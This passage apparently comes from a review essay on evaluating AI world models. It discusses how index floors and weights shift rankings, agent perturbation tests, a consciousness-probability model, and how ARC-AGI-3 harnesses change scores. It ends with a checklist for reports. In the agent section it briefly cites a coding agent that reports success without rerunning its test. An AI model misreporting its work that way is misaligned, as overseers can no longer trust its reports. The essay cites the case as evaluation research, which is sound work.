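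The choice of floor can matter a great deal. One intervention measure, called capture, is 1 if a model predicts the size of every effect exactly and 0 if it always predicts no effect. Its floor is set at −1, and its ceiling is 0.39 because randomness in the game makes perfect prediction impossible. Always predicting no effect therefore gives 1/1.39, or 72% completion. With the view of the whole game, all eleven models scored below this. The best, Claude Opus 5, had a capture score of −0.08, or 66% completion. With a floor of 0, its completion would be −21%, and differences between models on this measure would count about 3.6 times as much in the index.

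The weights also matter. The table shows completion at each level with the view of the whole game, the index across all three settings, and the results of a separate experiment in which each model advised a Flash-Next agent playing the game. The researchers measured how much this advice improved the agent's score compared with having the agent review its own plans.

| Adviser | Forecasting | Hidden facts | Interventions | Index | Gain from advice |
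|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24.1% | 12.3% | 19.7% | 16.9 | +0.19 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.6% | 2.8% | 26.7% | 21.9 | −0.66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7% | 26.0% | 19.0% | 27.7 | +1.40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 19.7% | 37.7% | 29.5 | +1.28 |

Sol is ahead of Kimi when the three levels have equal weights. Kimi would be ahead if forecasting counted for more than about 53% and the other two levels shared the rest equally. A model's score on hidden facts was the best guide to the value of its advice. That score ranks the four advisers in the same order as their gains, while the index reverses two neighbouring pairs. With only four advisers and several columns to choose from, the match could be a coincidence, but it shows how a total might hide useful information in the separate scores.

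To validate the index, Li, Yu and colleagues compared it with scores from three projects that test forecasts of real events. The correlations ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, though each comparison included only four to six models. The index's correlation with a general index of AI capability was lower, at 0.76, so they conclude that it tracks forecasting more closely than general ability. The evidence for this is weak, because the correlation with forecasting falls to 0.73 when they pool the comparisons, and the general index also correlates with the forecasting scores.

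### Agentic Cognitive Depth

In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) propose scoring language-model agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, on five criteria without combining the scores into a total. Four of the criteria correspond to the usual parts of such an agent (control flow, memory, tools and planning), and the fifth covers monitoring of the whole run. Each criterion has a score from 0 to 1 and a *perturbation test*, which changes one thing about a task and compares the agent's behaviour with and without the change.

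| Criterion | Change to the task | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Context sensitivity | edit relevant and irrelevant details | only the relevant edits change the response |
| Temporal continuity | add contradictory facts, or delay the use of a fact | the agent notices the contradiction and recalls the fact |
| Multimodal coordination | remove tools or types of input | the full set works better than any single one |
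| Adaptive interaction | insert different errors into tool outputs | the agent changes its plan to suit the error |
| Metacognitive monitoring | vary the difficulty, or set an impossible task | confidence and effort change accordingly |

The criteria assume that the agent maintains a world model, which Upreti and colleagues divide into seven components: knowledge of the domain, the effects of tools, the dynamics of the environment, the agent itself, other agents, the task, and cause and effect. They acknowledge that the components overlap. The effects of tools, for instance, are a special case of cause and effect.

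This profile measures how well an agent uses information during a task, whereas the five dimensions measure the richness of its world model. The profile doesn't compare that model with the full set of states and transitions in a reference world. An agent could coordinate its tools well while relying on an inaccurate model. Only temporal continuity corresponds closely to one of the five dimensions, memory.

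Failures that are counted separately can also depend on one another. Upreti and colleagues describe a coding agent that corrects a faulty comparison, reintroduces the fault in a later edit, and reports success without rerunning the test. They count failures of memory, planning and control flow in this one run, and recommend examining the steps to find the root cause.

So far there is no evidence that the profile works. Upreti and colleagues call their example profiles illustrative and leave building a benchmark to future work. They do make the testable prediction that agents with the same overall success rate will have different profiles, and that the differences will predict how the agents fail in use.

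### The Digital Consciousness Model

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, go to the other extreme and combine 206 indicators into a probability that a system is conscious. They face a similar problem of combining evidence, though on a different subject. Experts estimate how likely a system is to have each indicator, such as an internal representation of itself. The indicators provide evidence about 20 broader features, including attention and intelligence. Thirteen "stances", based on theories and less formal views of consciousness, give the features different weights. The model starts each system at a probability of one in six and updates that probability on the evidence.

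For large language models from 2024, the result was 8%, whether the stances were weighted equally or by the ratings of 13 experts. This is some evidence that weights can matter less than feared. But individual stances gave median results from 2% to 57%, so someone who accepted only one of them could reach a very different conclusion. The 8% is also a median, and the average of the 13 stances' medians would be at least 9.6%, because four of them are above the starting probability and one of those is 57%.

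The starting probability makes a large difference too. The result for humans was 85%, but it rises to 95% with a starting probability of one half. Shiller and colleagues therefore put more trust in comparisons between systems and in the likelihood ratio, which measures how far the evidence moves the odds:

likelihood ratio = (odds after the evidence) / (odds before the evidence)

The ratio was about 28 for humans and 0.43 for the 2024 language models, so the evidence counted for consciousness in humans and mildly against it in the language models.

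Correlated indicators risk double counting. Shiller and colleagues cite Wittgenstein's example of a man who buys a second copy of the same newspaper to check that a story is true. They reduce the risk by grouping related indicators under a shared feature, though they still treat the indicators within each group as independent. One could likewise group the corridor-test scores that depend on remembering a press.

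Nobody can check the model's results against known facts about which systems are conscious, so Shiller and colleagues check that it gives plausible results for familiar cases, such as humans and the 1960s chatbot ELIZA (0.6%), and that changes to the starting probability do not change the ranking of systems. Researchers who measure world models have an advantage because they can build predictors with known faults and check whether the tests detect those faults.

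### For and against a single number

The best argument for combining the five results into one number is that someone choosing a simulator for a robot can use only one at a time, and a table of five results doesn't rank the candidates. A single number also makes progress easier to track over the years, and an average of many noisy measurements can be steadier than any one of them.

Sometimes researchers can choose between models without a total score. The full predictor does at least as well as the other two on every test, so it comes first however the tests are weighted. When each model is better at something, the right weights depend on the purpose. For example, a robot's simulator may need causal reach more than counterfactual flexibility. A score weighted for that purpose is easy to defend, provided the researcher fixes the weights before seeing the results.

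A general richness score has no specific purpose that could determine its weights, and weighting the dimensions equally is still a choice. The score is also sensitive to floors and to dependence between the dimensions. Reports should therefore present the profile of five separate results as the main finding and state the purpose of any total.

### Faults that can affect every test

Scores near the top or bottom of a scale give little information. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that an agent has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a test. With one, the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. With the other, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, so more reasoning could barely raise the score. A second measure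 can help when scores are this high. ARC Prize also counts actions, and in the second harness the model, at its maximum reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels. To interpret a score near the floor, we need to know the best possible score. For example, if the gate's starting position is random and hidden, even a perfect model can predict it only half the time.

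Wording can change a score even when the world stays the same. Warrier and colleagues found large differences between versions of their instructions, and they recommend that evaluators use several wordings and report the variation. Evaluators also need to run each wording more than once to separate the effect of wording from chance.

A poor result may also mean that the test failed to bring out an ability the model has. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes settings that let the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with these settings. OpenAI is reporting on its own product, but ARC Prize found a similar effect with GPT-6 Astra, whose best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with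 a harness that preserved its reasoning.

To guard against false readings, evaluators can test models under several reasonable set-ups and compare them only under the same one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how press reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses.

A narrow reference world can make a model look better or worse than it is. For example, the one-way predictor would score 100% if it were tested only on runs with at most one press. The background to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) describes the evidence for world models as inconsistent across artificial domains. Testers should therefore vary the rules and layout of a world, and ideally repeat the test in a different kind of world.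 *CivWorldBench* varies the rules and layout, but only within one kind of world, since all its worlds run on one game engine. ARC-AGI-3 has many different games, but their rules are all deterministic.

Finally, it may be unclear whether a score measures the network alone or the network with its tools. In a third ARC-AGI-3 harness, Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the guards' patrols and compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Even ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward its own notes, a form of external memory. A tester can run the same problems with and without each tool, and put false information in a note to see whether the model depends on it. As with written-out reasoning, which score matters depends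 on how it will be used.

### What a report should state

- the reference world, the features tested, and how much the test worlds varied
- the exact system, including its settings, harness, tools, notes and allowance for written reasoning
- each of the five results in its own unit, with "not tested" where that applies
- the scores of a trivial predictor and of the best possible one on the same questions
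- the variation across wordings and repeated runs
- which scores improved when the tester supplied a missing piece
- the controls for any probes, what is known about the training data, and the assumptions behind any counterfactual without a unique answer
- for any total, its purpose, formula, weights, floors and ceilings, and whether the researcher fixed them in advance
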